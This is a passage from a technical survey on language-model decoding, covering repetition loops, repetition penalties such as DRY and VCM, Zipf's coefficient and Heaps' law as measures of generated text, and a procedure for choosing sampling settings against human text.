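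Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters also produced more repetitive text after further training on the more repetitive of two datasets. The original model's output had a rep-2 of 47.8%. Training on instructions and answers with a rep-2 of 5.5% reduced this to 15.1%, while training on examples built from Wikipedia, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%.

These datasets differed in more than repetition, and sorting text by repetition probably also sorts it by subject and style. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the full dataset while randomly hiding repeated n-grams from its attention. Repetition in the output fell substantially. But hiding earlier copies also makes it harder for a model to learn to copy, so the result fits an explanation based on copying just as well.

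That explanation centres on induction heads, parts of a model's attention mechanism that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They help a model repeat a character's name correctly, but they also support loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) lists them among the proposed mechanisms, along with individual neurons linked to repetition.

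The two explanations may be compatible. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training data determines whether induction heads form. It also notes that the experiments best able to establish causes have covered few models, because researchers had to train each one themselves.

The training objective may also contribute to loops. Standard training scores only a model's predictions of existing text, so it never penalises the model for continuing a loop. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for tokens that have already appeared. When Xu and colleagues compared methods under greedy decoding, it cut rep-4 from 44.2% to 28.3%, and a version that also penalised repeated phrases in the model's own output cut it to 7.6%. However, the texts with the least repetition often had little to do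 with the prompt, and penalising repeated tokens did not remove the self-reinforcement.

Xu and colleagues' own method, DITTO, did remove it. They trained the model on artificially repeated sentences to give each copy half the probability of the one before. Rep-4 fell only to 22.0%, but the MAUVE score rose from 0.34 to 0.77, the highest in the comparison.

The success of these methods doesn't prove that the standard objective causes loops. DITTO also supplied examples that human text almost entirely lacks, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data repeated the previous one. When the same line does appear five times in a row, the text may well be a chant or a computer log, and a sixth copy is a sensible prediction. Pipis and colleagues showed that a model can learn to continue a loop from very few examples. They trained small models on an artificial path-finding task and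 made 0.1% of the examples endless loops. Once such a model had started looping, the probability that it would continue rose toward 1.

### Loops in reasoning models

Loops have returned in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested several open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's workings looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

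OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose reasoning it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A student that learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues identify errors in learning as a key cause of looping.

They use a simple case to explain how such errors can produce loops. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it will give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, and greedy decoding selects it again and again.

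Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the students' responses were still longer than their teacher's. Raising the temperature can therefore lower the repetition rate to the right level without correcting the underlying errors.

### Penalties for repeated tokens

Many programs can lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If z_i is the score of token i and c_i is the number of times it has occurred, the common penalties work as follows.

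| Penalty | New score for a token that has appeared |
|---|---|
| Presence | z_i − β |
| Frequency | z_i − α × c_i |
| Repetition | z_i / θ if z_i is positive, z_i × θ if it is negative |

The repetition penalty comes from the CTRL paper, which used θ = 1.2. Chen and Wang point out that its strength depends on where zero falls on a model's scale of scores. Suppose a repeated token scores 4 and a new one scores 3. Dividing the repeated token's score by 1.2 lowers it to 3.33, which is still ahead. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the penalty would now lower the repeated token from 14 to 11.67, behind the new one at 13.

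Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem, but a fixed penalty has the least effect on the strongest loops. Subtracting 1 from a token's score multiplies its odds by 0.37, if none of the alternatives has appeared before. A looping token with a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.97, while a character's name with a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, at least 77% of the repeated passages stayed locked under top-p sampling with a presence penalty of 1.

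A frequency penalty that counts over the whole text grows with every repetition, and no passage stayed locked in a loop under it. But the penalty also grows each time an ordinary word appears. Once "the" has appeared 20 times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 10 from its score and divides its odds by about 22,000.

A repetition penalty can match the human repetition rate and still distort the writing. A user can raise the penalty until rep-4 reaches the human 1.10%, but rep-4 doesn't show which words the text repeats. Human writers reuse names and articles freely but rarely repeat whole sentences. A penalty on single tokens discourages both kinds of repetition, and can push the model toward needless synonyms or new names. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, adding a repetition penalty of 1.2 reduced detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. This suggests that the penalty changes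 the text broadly, though not necessarily in a way that makes it more human.

A more selective method is to penalise repeated sequences. DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", is a sampling method popular among people who run models on their own computers. It penalises a token only if it would extend a copy of earlier text. When the last M tokens match an earlier passage and M is at least 2, the default penalty is

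0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

The penalty is 0.8 for a match of 2 tokens and 70 for a match of 10. Matches stop at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting, so loops made of short lines or quoted dialogue can still occur. Chen and Wang added a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this addition reduced the number with loops from 167 to 34.

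Selective penalties can also reduce accuracy. DRY lowered it by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Chen and Wang's count-based penalty, used without DRY's penalty on match length, restored the original accuracy. It left loops in 92 of the 1,800 outputs, but only one of those loops continued to the length limit.

### Variance-Calibrated Modulation

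Ding and colleagues object to fixed penalties because the scale of a model's scores varies from step to step. Their alternative in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Variance-Calibrated Modulation (VCM), adjusts the scores before any truncation:

new z_i = z_i + α × [(z_i − b_i) − c_i × σ]

Here b_i is the token's score when the model has no context, c_i is how many times it appears in the last 128 tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the current scores across the vocabulary. The strength α lies between 0 and 1. The difference z_i − b_i favours words that the context makes more likely than usual over words that are common everywhere. The other term is a frequency penalty proportional to σ, so doubling all the scores would double the penalty. If α is 0.1, σ is 3 and a token has appeared four times, the penalty is 1.2.

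Ding and colleagues tested VCM by having models continue Wikipedia articles. MAUVE is on a scale of 0 to 100 here.

| Model and sampler | rep-2 | rep-2 with VCM | MAUVE | MAUVE with VCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, top-p | 80.6% | 58.9% | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, min-k | 86.0% | 75.7% | 1.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, top-p | 16.6% | 12.7% | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, min-p | 35.6% | 22.6% | 73.4 | 87.5 |

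VCM reduced repetition in every case, but Qwen3-8B remained extremely repetitive, with a rep-2 between 55% and 76% across nine samplers. The Wikipedia-based training examples that Li and colleagues used had a rep-2 of 10.3%, which is a rough guide to the human level, although text lengths and tokenizers differ. By that standard, VCM brought Llama-3-8B with top-p close to human text.

VCM slowed generation by less than 2% and did not reduce accuracy on mathematics problems. On GSM8K at temperature 1, adding it to top-p raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%. The best α varies by task, and stories and articles need a stronger adjustment than mathematics. The tests covered only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Writing quality was judged by language models rather than people.

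The formula may also not work as intended. Ding and colleagues intend σ to be large when the model is confident, so that the penalty is strongest in a loop. But σ is calculated over the whole vocabulary, and among 100,000 tokens, one score 20 points above the average adds only 0.004 to the variance. A step with one near-certain token could therefore have almost the same σ as a step with many good options. VCM still counts single tokens, so a necessary name in a story gets the same penalty as an equally frequent word in a loop.

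## Zipf's coefficient: measuring how often common and rare words are used

A text can avoid loops and still draw on too few words. Zipf's coefficient describes how a collection of texts divides its words between the common and the rare. To calculate it, one counts every word and ranks the words from most to least frequent. In human writing, the frequency f of the word at rank r roughly follows

f(r) = C / r^s

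This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. C is the frequency of the most common word, and the exponent s is Zipf's coefficient, which is usually close to 1. When s is 1, the second most common word appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word collection of American English, "the" appears 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times.

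Small differences in s have large effects further down the ranking. The table assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 words that follows the law exactly. Holtzman and colleagues found the value 0.93 for human web text.

| s | Fall in frequency from rank 1 to rank 1,000 | Share of the text from words beyond rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 617-fold | 44% |
| 1.00 | 1,000-fold | 34% |
| 1.20 | 3,981-fold | 14% |

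A larger coefficient therefore means that rare words make up less of the text. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (Sen, Sengupta and Dasgupta, 2025) states the reverse, that a higher coefficient suggests an overuse of rare words, but its own results suggest otherwise. Of the decoders compared on story writing, the one with the lowest coefficient (1.08) had the most varied wording, with a diversity score of 0.88, and the one with the highest (1.30) had the least varied, at 0.83. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) correctly states that a larger exponent means a faster drop in frequency. Someone who followed the reversed reading and measured 1.2 against a human value of 1.09 would lower the temperature, which usually removes even more rare words.

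### Fitting the coefficient

Taking logarithms turns the law into the equation of a straight line:

log f(r) = log C − s × log r

When word frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, the points should fall along a line with slope −s. Pillutla and colleagues take the coefficient from the best-fitting line, and most comparisons of decoding settings do the same.

The alternative is maximum likelihood, which treats each word of the text as a random draw from a Zipf distribution and looks for the s that makes the observed counts most probable. If c_r is the count of the word at rank r and N is the total number of words, the quantity to maximise is

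L(s) = −N × log Z(s) − s × Σ_r c_r × log r, where Z(s) = Σ_k 1 / k^s

No formula gives the best s directly, so a computer searches for it.

The two methods can give different values of s for the same text. If a 100-word text contains only four different words, which appear 50, 25, 15 and 10 times, the line gives s = 1.15 and maximum likelihood gives 1.11. The line counts each rank as one point, however often the word appears, while maximum likelihood gives each occurrence equal weight. In a real collection, the thousands of words that appear only once or twice supply most of the points for the line, although they make up a small part of the text. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, chose maximum likelihood because earlier work had found least-squares fits of power laws unreliable.

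Their version allows infinitely many ranks, so the sum Z(s) is finite only if s is above 1, and it can't produce a value such as 0.93. Ending the sum at the size of the vocabulary removes this restriction. Meister and Cotterell's value for Wikipedia was 1.20, but the difference from Holtzman and colleagues' 0.93 may reflect the fitting method as much as the writing. Coefficients can be compared safely only if they were calculated using the same procedure.

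### What else moves the estimate

The amount of text can affect the measured slope because a word cannot appear a fraction of a time. If s is 1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the word at rank r should appear about 877/r times in a text of 10,000 words. Beyond rank 877 the expected count is below one, so the observed curve ends in a long flat step of words that each appear once. In a text of a million words, even the rarest word should appear once or twice. A line fitted through all the ranks can therefore change slope as a collection grows, even if the source stays the same, so the human and generated collections need equal numbers of words.

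The range of ranks also matters, because real texts depart from Zipf's law among both the most common and the rarest words. Berman and Stapleton (2026) note in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* that the few most common words often appear more than the law predicts, and that the frequency of rare words depends heavily on the subject and on chance. In a collection of newsgroup posts, their calculations from the law were most stable when they used words ranked between about 100 and 2,000.

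Counting tokens instead of words also changes the coefficient. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. When Berman and Stapleton applied it to film reviews, the fitted exponent moved toward 1 as the number of merges increased. Two models with different tokenizers could therefore have different coefficients even if they produced the same sentences. Meister and Cotterell avoided this by joining the tokens into whole words before counting.

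Some studies use a coefficient of 1 as the target instead of measuring human text. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) uses this target with the same 5,000 prompts as Holtzman and colleagues, who measured 0.93 for human text. A decoder tuned to reach 1 on those prompts would use too few rare words.

### A bend in the curve

A single straight line may not fit the whole curve. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, fitted two lines, one for a core vocabulary of the 2,000 most common words and one for the extended vocabulary beyond it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite eight collections of human text while keeping the meaning. The ninth collection, HC3, pairs people's answers to questions with ChatGPT's. The table covers four of these nine collections.

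| Collection | Core slope, human | Core slope, model | Extended slope, human | Extended slope, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum answers) | 1.064 | 0.952 | 1.648 | 1.851 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 0.887 | 0.845 | 1.653 | 1.772 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.885 | 0.887 | 1.727 | 1.793 |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | 1.022 | 1.014 | 1.700 | 1.789 |

The models used common words more evenly than people did in every collection except SCIDOCS. In all nine collections, the models' use of less common words dropped faster than people's as the words got rarer. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts when Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 rewrote three of the collections.

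A single coefficient can hide both differences. On MS MARCO, the fitted slopes imply that frequency falls about 850-fold between ranks 1 and 2,000 in human text and 620-fold in the model's. By rank 20,000, the total falls are about 38,000-fold and 37,000-fold, because the model's steeper second slope largely offsets its flatter first one. A straight line from rank 1 to rank 20,000 would have a slope of 1.07 for the human text and 1.06 for the model's.

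Sample size may explain part of the gap in some collections, because the model shortened the texts in three of them by about a fifth. But both differences also appear in ANTIQUE and MS MARCO, where the rewritten passages were almost as long as the originals.

Huang and colleagues repeated the rewriting of three collections at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and the extended slope stayed steeper than the human one at every temperature. They attribute the flatter core to training on human feedback, which they think rewards clear and explicit wording, and the steeper extension to the difficulty of learning rare words. Both explanations are plausible, but all the models had been post-trained, so separating the effects would require a comparison with the base versions.

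The choice of reference text matters at least as much as the factors above. Among the human collections, the core slope ranged from 0.87 for encyclopedia-style passages to 1.07 for a finance forum, so someone who used an encyclopedia as the reference when tuning a model to write forum posts would aim for the wrong value.

### Why temperature does not scale the coefficient

Temperature has a simple effect on a single prediction. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, had ten open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters read ten books, and sorted the scores behind each prediction from highest to lowest. Among the top 2,000 tokens, the score at rank r was close to

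z(r) = μ − a × ln r

where μ is a constant for that prediction. The softmax turns this into probabilities proportional to 1 / r^a, which is the Zipf pattern that Mirostat assumes. The average slope a ranged from 1.41 for one GPT-2 model to 1.70 for Pythia-1B, and the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models fell between 1.56 and 1.66.

Random numbers drawn from a bell curve and sorted in the same way fit a line about as well, so the good fit is less remarkable than it looks. Training does change the slope. Narashiman and colleagues found that in two Pythia models it rose from 0.2 before training to about 1.6 at the end, measured over the top 500 tokens.

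Dividing every score by a temperature T also divides the slope by T, so the exponent a becomes a/T. If a is 1.6, the most probable token at a temperature of 1 is about 1,600 times as probable as the token at rank 100. At a temperature of 0.8, the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 10,000.

The same temperature doesn't raise the coefficient of the finished text by a quarter, because the most probable token differs from one prediction to the next. A word's frequency in a text is the average of its probabilities across all the contexts that occur. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and word A has a probability of 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, while word B has the reverse. Each word makes up half the text. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, but each word still makes up half the text if the contexts stay equally common.

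The contexts may not stay equally common, because each chosen token becomes part of the context for later ones. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, point out that applying temperature at each step generally differs from applying it to whole texts. For example, suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, two endings are equally likely, and after B only one is possible. The three possible texts then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of the B text to 0.47. Applying the same temperature at each step lowers it to 0.31, because A is the more likely first token.

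The direction of the effect usually carries over. Holtzman and colleagues found that pure sampling slightly overused rare words and that lower temperatures avoided them. Measuring the size of the change requires generating text and counting the words.

### How sampled text fits Zipf's law and Heaps' law

Meister and Cotterell tested whether generated text follows the statistical patterns of human text. They trained five models on English Wikipedia: two transformers (the design behind current language models), two older kinds of neural network, and a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Each model generated a million documents with each of pure sampling, top-p and a randomised form of beam search. The reference text was a million Wikipedia documents.

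Alongside Zipf's law they tested Heaps' law, which describes how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. The number of different words in a document of n words is roughly

u(n) = K × n^β

where β is below 1 because new words become scarcer as the document continues. For the human documents, K was 1.39 and β was 0.841, so a document of 100 words would contain about 67 different ones, and a document of 200 words about 120.

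They measured the fit between two curves with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The table shows results for the better transformer and the trigram model.

| Text | Zipf's coefficient | Distance from the human rank-frequency curve | Heaps' β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.200 | – | 0.841 |
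| Transformer, pure sampling | 1.199 | 0.004 | 0.861 |
| Transformer, top-p | 1.204 | 0.029 | 0.841 |
| Transformer, randomised beam search | 1.199 | 0.024 | 0.889 |
| Trigram, pure sampling | 1.198 | 0.005 | 0.902 |
| Trigram, randomised beam search | 1.260 | 0.251 | 0.854 |

One caption in the paper gives the human coefficient as 1.120. This is probably a misprint, because the curves are too close together for a gap of 0.08.

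Neither the human nor the generated text followed Zipf's law closely. The human curve was 0.148 away from the ideal one. The trigram model with beam search came closest, at 0.119, but Meister and Cotterell judged its text the worst of all. Closeness to the law is therefore a poor sign of quality, which is another reason to aim for the coefficient of human text instead of 1.

Text can easily match the human value without resembling human text in other ways. With pure sampling, the trigram model came within 0.002 of the human value, but its text was incoherent. The transformer with beam search came within 0.001, but its documents averaged about 13 words instead of 57, and common function words made up 18% of the text instead of 28%.

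The choice of pattern also changes which decoder looks best. Pure sampling reproduced the rank-frequency curve more accurately than top-p, but top-p brought the transformers' vocabulary growth closest to that of human text. Even with top-p, the gap widened as documents got longer. No combination of model and decoder matched every pattern tested. The models were small by current standards, and all the text came from one English source.

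### Shuffled words and random typing

The trigram result follows from how the coefficient works. It uses only word counts, as Pillutla and colleagues note, so reordering the texts or the words within them leaves it unchanged. Shuffling all the words in a novel, for example, would give the same coefficient, but measures of the links between positions, such as the mutual information that Kühn and Rosenow use, would fall almost to zero.

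A Zipf-like curve doesn't even require real words. In the 1950s, the psychologist George Miller and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot showed that random typing can produce one. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, works through a version in which a typist presses the space bar with probability q and otherwise hits one of m letter keys, all equally likely. Each extra letter makes a particular word less probable by a factor of m / (1 − q). It also multiplies the number of possible words by m, which pushes the word's rank down by about the same factor. Together these give a frequency proportional to 1 / r^α, with

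α = 1 − ln(1 − q) / ln m

With 26 letters, α is 1.01 if one keystroke in 27 is a space, 1.07 if one in five is, and 1.20 if 48% are. Meister and Cotterell also fitted a value of 1.20 to Wikipedia.

Random typing only roughly resembles language. All words of the same length are equally probable, so the curve descends in steps, and word lengths follow a simpler pattern than in any real language. Berman suggests using random typing as a baseline, because only a text's departures from it can be evidence of anything linguistic.

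Given these objections, the coefficient can't prove that text is well written, but it can still help in choosing decoding settings. A match with human text is weak evidence of quality, but a clear mismatch shows that the decoder uses common and rare words in the wrong proportions. Random typing and shuffled novels don't arise in this comparison, because all the candidate texts come from one language model. Calculating the coefficient requires only counting how often each word appears and fitting a line, with no second model or human readers. Because it doesn't depend on a model's probabilities, it can also reveal a shortage of rare words in text whose average perplexity looks right.

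Ranking runs of words as well as single words captures some of the word order that single-word counts miss. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) does this for runs of two, three or more words, and treats a steeper curve as a sign of more repetitive text. Shuffling a novel would break up its common phrases and change these curves, but they still don't measure whether a paragraph makes sense. For rare words, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* also measures the share of different words that appear only once, which doesn't require fitting a line.

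### Reaching the human value by inverting probabilities

Truncation removes unlikely tokens, so it tends to push the coefficient above the human value. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting*, argue that the likeliest tokens need correcting too, since they are the ones that feed repetition. Their decoder works in three steps:

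1. Remove unlikely tokens with top-k and top-p together, along with most tokens whose probability is less than a hundredth of the highest.
2. Find the "head", the tokens whose probabilities stand far above the rest. If Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the remaining probabilities, the head contains those of at least Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).
3. Share the head's total probability among its tokens in proportion to 1/p.

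The last step reverses the probability ranking of the tokens in the head. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 would get 0.09, 0.18 and 0.28. When only a few tokens remain after the first step, no token is in the head, so the decoder does not change confident predictions.

Zhang and colleagues report that this decoder can reach the human coefficient of 0.93 and that top-p cannot at any value of p. They also compared settings chosen for their closeness to human perplexity:

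| Decoder | Coefficient, GPT-2 Small | Coefficient, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| Top-k, k = 200 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Inverse weighting, p = 0.8, k = 640 | 1.05 | 1.17 |

The inversion clearly lowers the coefficient. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the head so tightly that inversion rarely applied, the coefficient for GPT-2 XL rose from 1.17 to 1.54. But neither model matched both human perplexity and the human coefficient of 0.93 at the same setting. Reaching that coefficient takes looser truncation, which raises perplexity, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method breaks down when p exceeds 0.9.

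Top-p's failure in the later experiment probably has more to do with the prompt than with truncation. All 5,000 texts from each decoder continued the same four words, "She walks in beauty", from a poem by Lord Byron. Texts with the same opening tend to share subjects and vocabulary, which concentrates the word counts and raises the coefficient. The human value of 0.93 is very unlikely to have come from a single poem, and it is the same as Holtzman and colleagues' figure for thousands of different web documents. When they gave GPT-2 Large a different opening for each text, top-p at 0.95 came within 0.02 of the human value.

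Readers rated text generated with inverse weighting slightly higher than text generated with top-p or top-k. On a five-point scale, with 117 ratings per decoder, the overall scores for GPT-2 Small were 4.25 with inverse weighting, 4.11 with top-p and 4.15 with top-k. For GPT-2 XL they were 4.67, 4.57 and 4.60. However, inverse weighting did not make the texts less similar to one another. Self-BLEU, which measures this similarity, was 0.47 for GPT-2 XL with inverse weighting and 0.44 with top-p, compared with 0.31 for human text.

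## Reading a setting off the measures when they disagree

The inverse-weighting decoder never matched human perplexity and the human Zipf's coefficient at the same setting. The same difficulty appears in the 2019 comparison by Holtzman and colleagues that made human text a target for decoding.

### The GPT-2 comparison of 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Holtzman and colleagues had the model continue the openings of WebText documents held out of its training, using nine decoders. Each decoder produced 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens. The last column of the table converts the repetition rate into a number of texts.

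| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Zipf's coefficient | Repetition rate | Looping texts in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.28% | 14 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 73.66% | 3,683 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 28.94% | 1,447 |
| Randomised beam search, width 16 | 19.20 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.32% | 16 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.22% | 11 |
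| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.66% | 33 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.78% | 39 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.28% | 14 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 8.86% | 443 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.36% | 18 |

Choosing by perplexity alone would lead to top-p at 0.95, while choosing by repetition alone would lead to top-k at 640, which matches the human rate exactly. Pure sampling matches human text exactly on Zipf's coefficient, and ordinary beam search comes second, although more than a quarter of its texts end in a loop. Top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 640 tie on Self-BLEU.

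Beam search does so well on Zipf's coefficient because the coefficient is only the slope of a fitted line. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted word frequency against rank, the curve for beam search was clearly different from the human one. Beam search also produces shorter texts as the beam gets wider, and the amount of text can change the slope.

Adjusting p would not bring all the measures into line with human text. At 0.95, perplexity is slightly above the human value, so matching it would take a slightly lower p. But self-BLEU, Zipf's coefficient and the repetition rate are also slightly above their human values, and lowering p tends to raise all three, which moves them further from human text. Perplexity and Zipf's coefficient conflict in the same way for top-k at 640. Each of these decoders has a single parameter, and the model's errors affect several properties of the text at once.

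Which decoder comes closest to human perplexity also depends on which settings are in the table. Holtzman and colleagues point out that temperature, top-k and top-p can all be tuned to match human perplexity. The matching temperature lies between 0.9, where perplexity is 10.25, and 1, where it is 22.73. Perplexity is therefore useful for tuning each kind of decoder, but it can't show which kind is best once all have been tuned.

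Holtzman and colleagues concluded that only top-p met all their statistical criteria. The table alone doesn't support that, because top-k at 640 is about as close to human text as top-p. They rejected it partly because people rarely use values of k above 100, a reason unrelated to the text itself. A better reason is that likelihood varied widely among texts generated with a high k, which they took as a sign of incoherence. Average perplexity doesn't show this variation. Top-p also came first on HUSE, a score that combines statistics with human judgements.

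### How much of the difference is chance

Top-p and top-k with k = 640 differ by four looping texts out of 5,000. If both decoders had the same underlying rate, the difference between counts of this size would have a standard deviation of about √(14 + 18), or 5.7 texts, so a difference of four could easily arise by chance. Telling a true rate of 0.28% from one of 0.36% with 80% reliability would take about 78,000 texts from each source.

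The repetition rate is still good for identifying bad settings. At a temperature of 0.9, 33 texts looped, 19 more than among the human texts, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. Top-k at 40 is even further from the human count, and greedy decoding is so far from it that no test is needed. The four settings with between 11 and 18 looping texts are indistinguishable from human text on this measure.

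Perplexity separates the better settings more reliably than the other measures because every token contributes to it. Its gaps from human text are easier to interpret in bits per token. Measured in perplexity, pure sampling and beam search look about equally far from human text, with gaps of 10.35 and 10.90. In bits per token, pure sampling is 0.88 above human text and beam search is 3.06 below it. Top-p at 0.95 is 0.08 bits above human text, and top-k at 640 is 0.16 above.

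Holtzman and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. If the average surprise of individual texts had a standard deviation of 1 bit, the standard error over 5,000 texts would be 0.014 bits, and both gaps and the difference between them would be too large for sampling error to explain. The table gives Zipf's coefficient to only two decimal places, so rounding alone could account for much of a difference of 0.01.

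### Ways to combine the measures

The simplest method is to set a limit for each measure and reject any setting that breaks one. Suppose perplexity must be within 15% of the human value, self-BLEU and Zipf's coefficient within 0.03, and the repetition rate below 0.5%. Top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 640 both pass. If the perplexity limit is 10% instead, only top-p passes. If the perplexity limit stays at 15% but repetition must be within 0.05 percentage points of the human rate, only top-k passes.

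Another method puts the distances from human text on the same scale and adds them up. This avoids sharp cut-offs, but the choice of scale can determine which setting ranks first. The table shows the sum of the four distances under two common choices of scale, where lower is better.

| Scale for each gap | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Top-k, k = 640 | Pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the human value | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
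| Divided by the range across the nine decoders | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Dividing by the human value makes top-k the winner, but only because of the four looping texts. The human repetition rate is so low that a gap of 0.08 percentage points counts as an error of 29%, more than top-p's other three errors combined. Without repetition, top-p would win with 0.11 against top-k's 0.18. Dividing by the range instead makes the result depend partly on greedy decoding, which nobody would choose. Greedy decoding stretches the range of repetition rates to more than 73 percentage points, so the same gap almost disappears.

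A third method uses one measure to rule out settings and another to rank the rest. If the repetition rate must be below 0.5%, ranking by perplexity selects top-p, while ranking by Zipf's coefficient selects pure sampling, whose perplexity is almost twice the human value. Repetition works well for ruling out settings because it shows failures clearly but barely distinguishes between good settings. Perplexity is better for the ranking, and Zipf's coefficient and self-BLEU can serve as checks.

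Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decoded*, combined three measures into a single score called QText:

QText = 3 / (1/D + 1/M + 1/C)

D is the diversity product defined earlier, and M is MAUVE, which measures overall closeness to human text. C is the average log-probability of the generated tokens under a separate model, OPT-2.7B, rescaled to a maximum of 1. The formula takes the harmonic mean of the three, which is low whenever any one of them is low. For example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

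QText rises as text becomes more predictable (higher C) and less repetitive (higher D), even beyond the human values, so it does not measure closeness to human text. Human text averaged 87.37 on a scale of 0 to 100, while one setting of Mistral 7B scored 88.12 on news. The rescaling also uses the lowest and highest values of C in the comparison, so adding a very bad decoder can change the scores of all the others.

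Garces Arias and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between QText and the rankings of five readers. The diversity product alone had no significant correlation with the rankings. This is weak evidence against using diversity as a target, because a linear correlation can be near zero when readers prefer a middle value. A fairer test would correlate the rankings with how far each text's diversity is from the human value.

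### A procedure for choosing settings

These results suggest the following procedure for a base model:

1. Collect a few thousand human texts of the kind the model should write, if possible ones that were not in its training data. A model may have memorised parts of its training data, which would make the human perplexity too low. Set half of the texts aside.
2. Split each remaining text into an opening and a continuation. Use the openings as prompts, generate texts of the length that the application needs, and cut the human continuations to match.
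3. Choose one model to score both sets of texts, using its full distribution at temperature 1. The generating model will do. A separate model gives every generating model the same human target, which helps when comparing several.
4. Try widely spaced values of temperature, top-k or top-p, then closer ones around the best match. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range.
5. Estimate how much each measure varies by chance, as described below.
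6. Reject settings with clearly too many loops, then rank the others by their distance from human cross-entropy. Look for large gaps in Zipf's coefficient and self-BLEU.
7. Repeat the measurements for the best two or three settings with the texts set aside at the start.
8. Ask readers to compare texts from these settings without knowing which setting produced which.

For perplexity and the repetition rate, resampling gives a margin of error. The user draws 5,000 texts from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this many times. Resampling fails for self-BLEU, because a text drawn twice would match its own copy perfectly, and it distorts the counts of rare words, which affect Zipf's coefficient. For these two measures, generating several separate batches and seeing how much they differ works better. Comparing two equal batches of human text is useful for every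 measure. If a setting's output is closer to human text than the two human batches are to each other, the user can't identify a better setting with that amount of data.

When 60 settings are compared, the best one's apparent closeness to human text is usually partly due to chance. Testing that setting on new prompts, from the texts set aside, shows how much of the closeness remains.

Detecting a 60% preference among readers for one setting over another, with 80% reliability, takes about 200 comparisons. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 800. If readers show no clear preference after that many comparisons, the choice between the settings probably doesn't matter much for that use.

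### Whether good settings carry over

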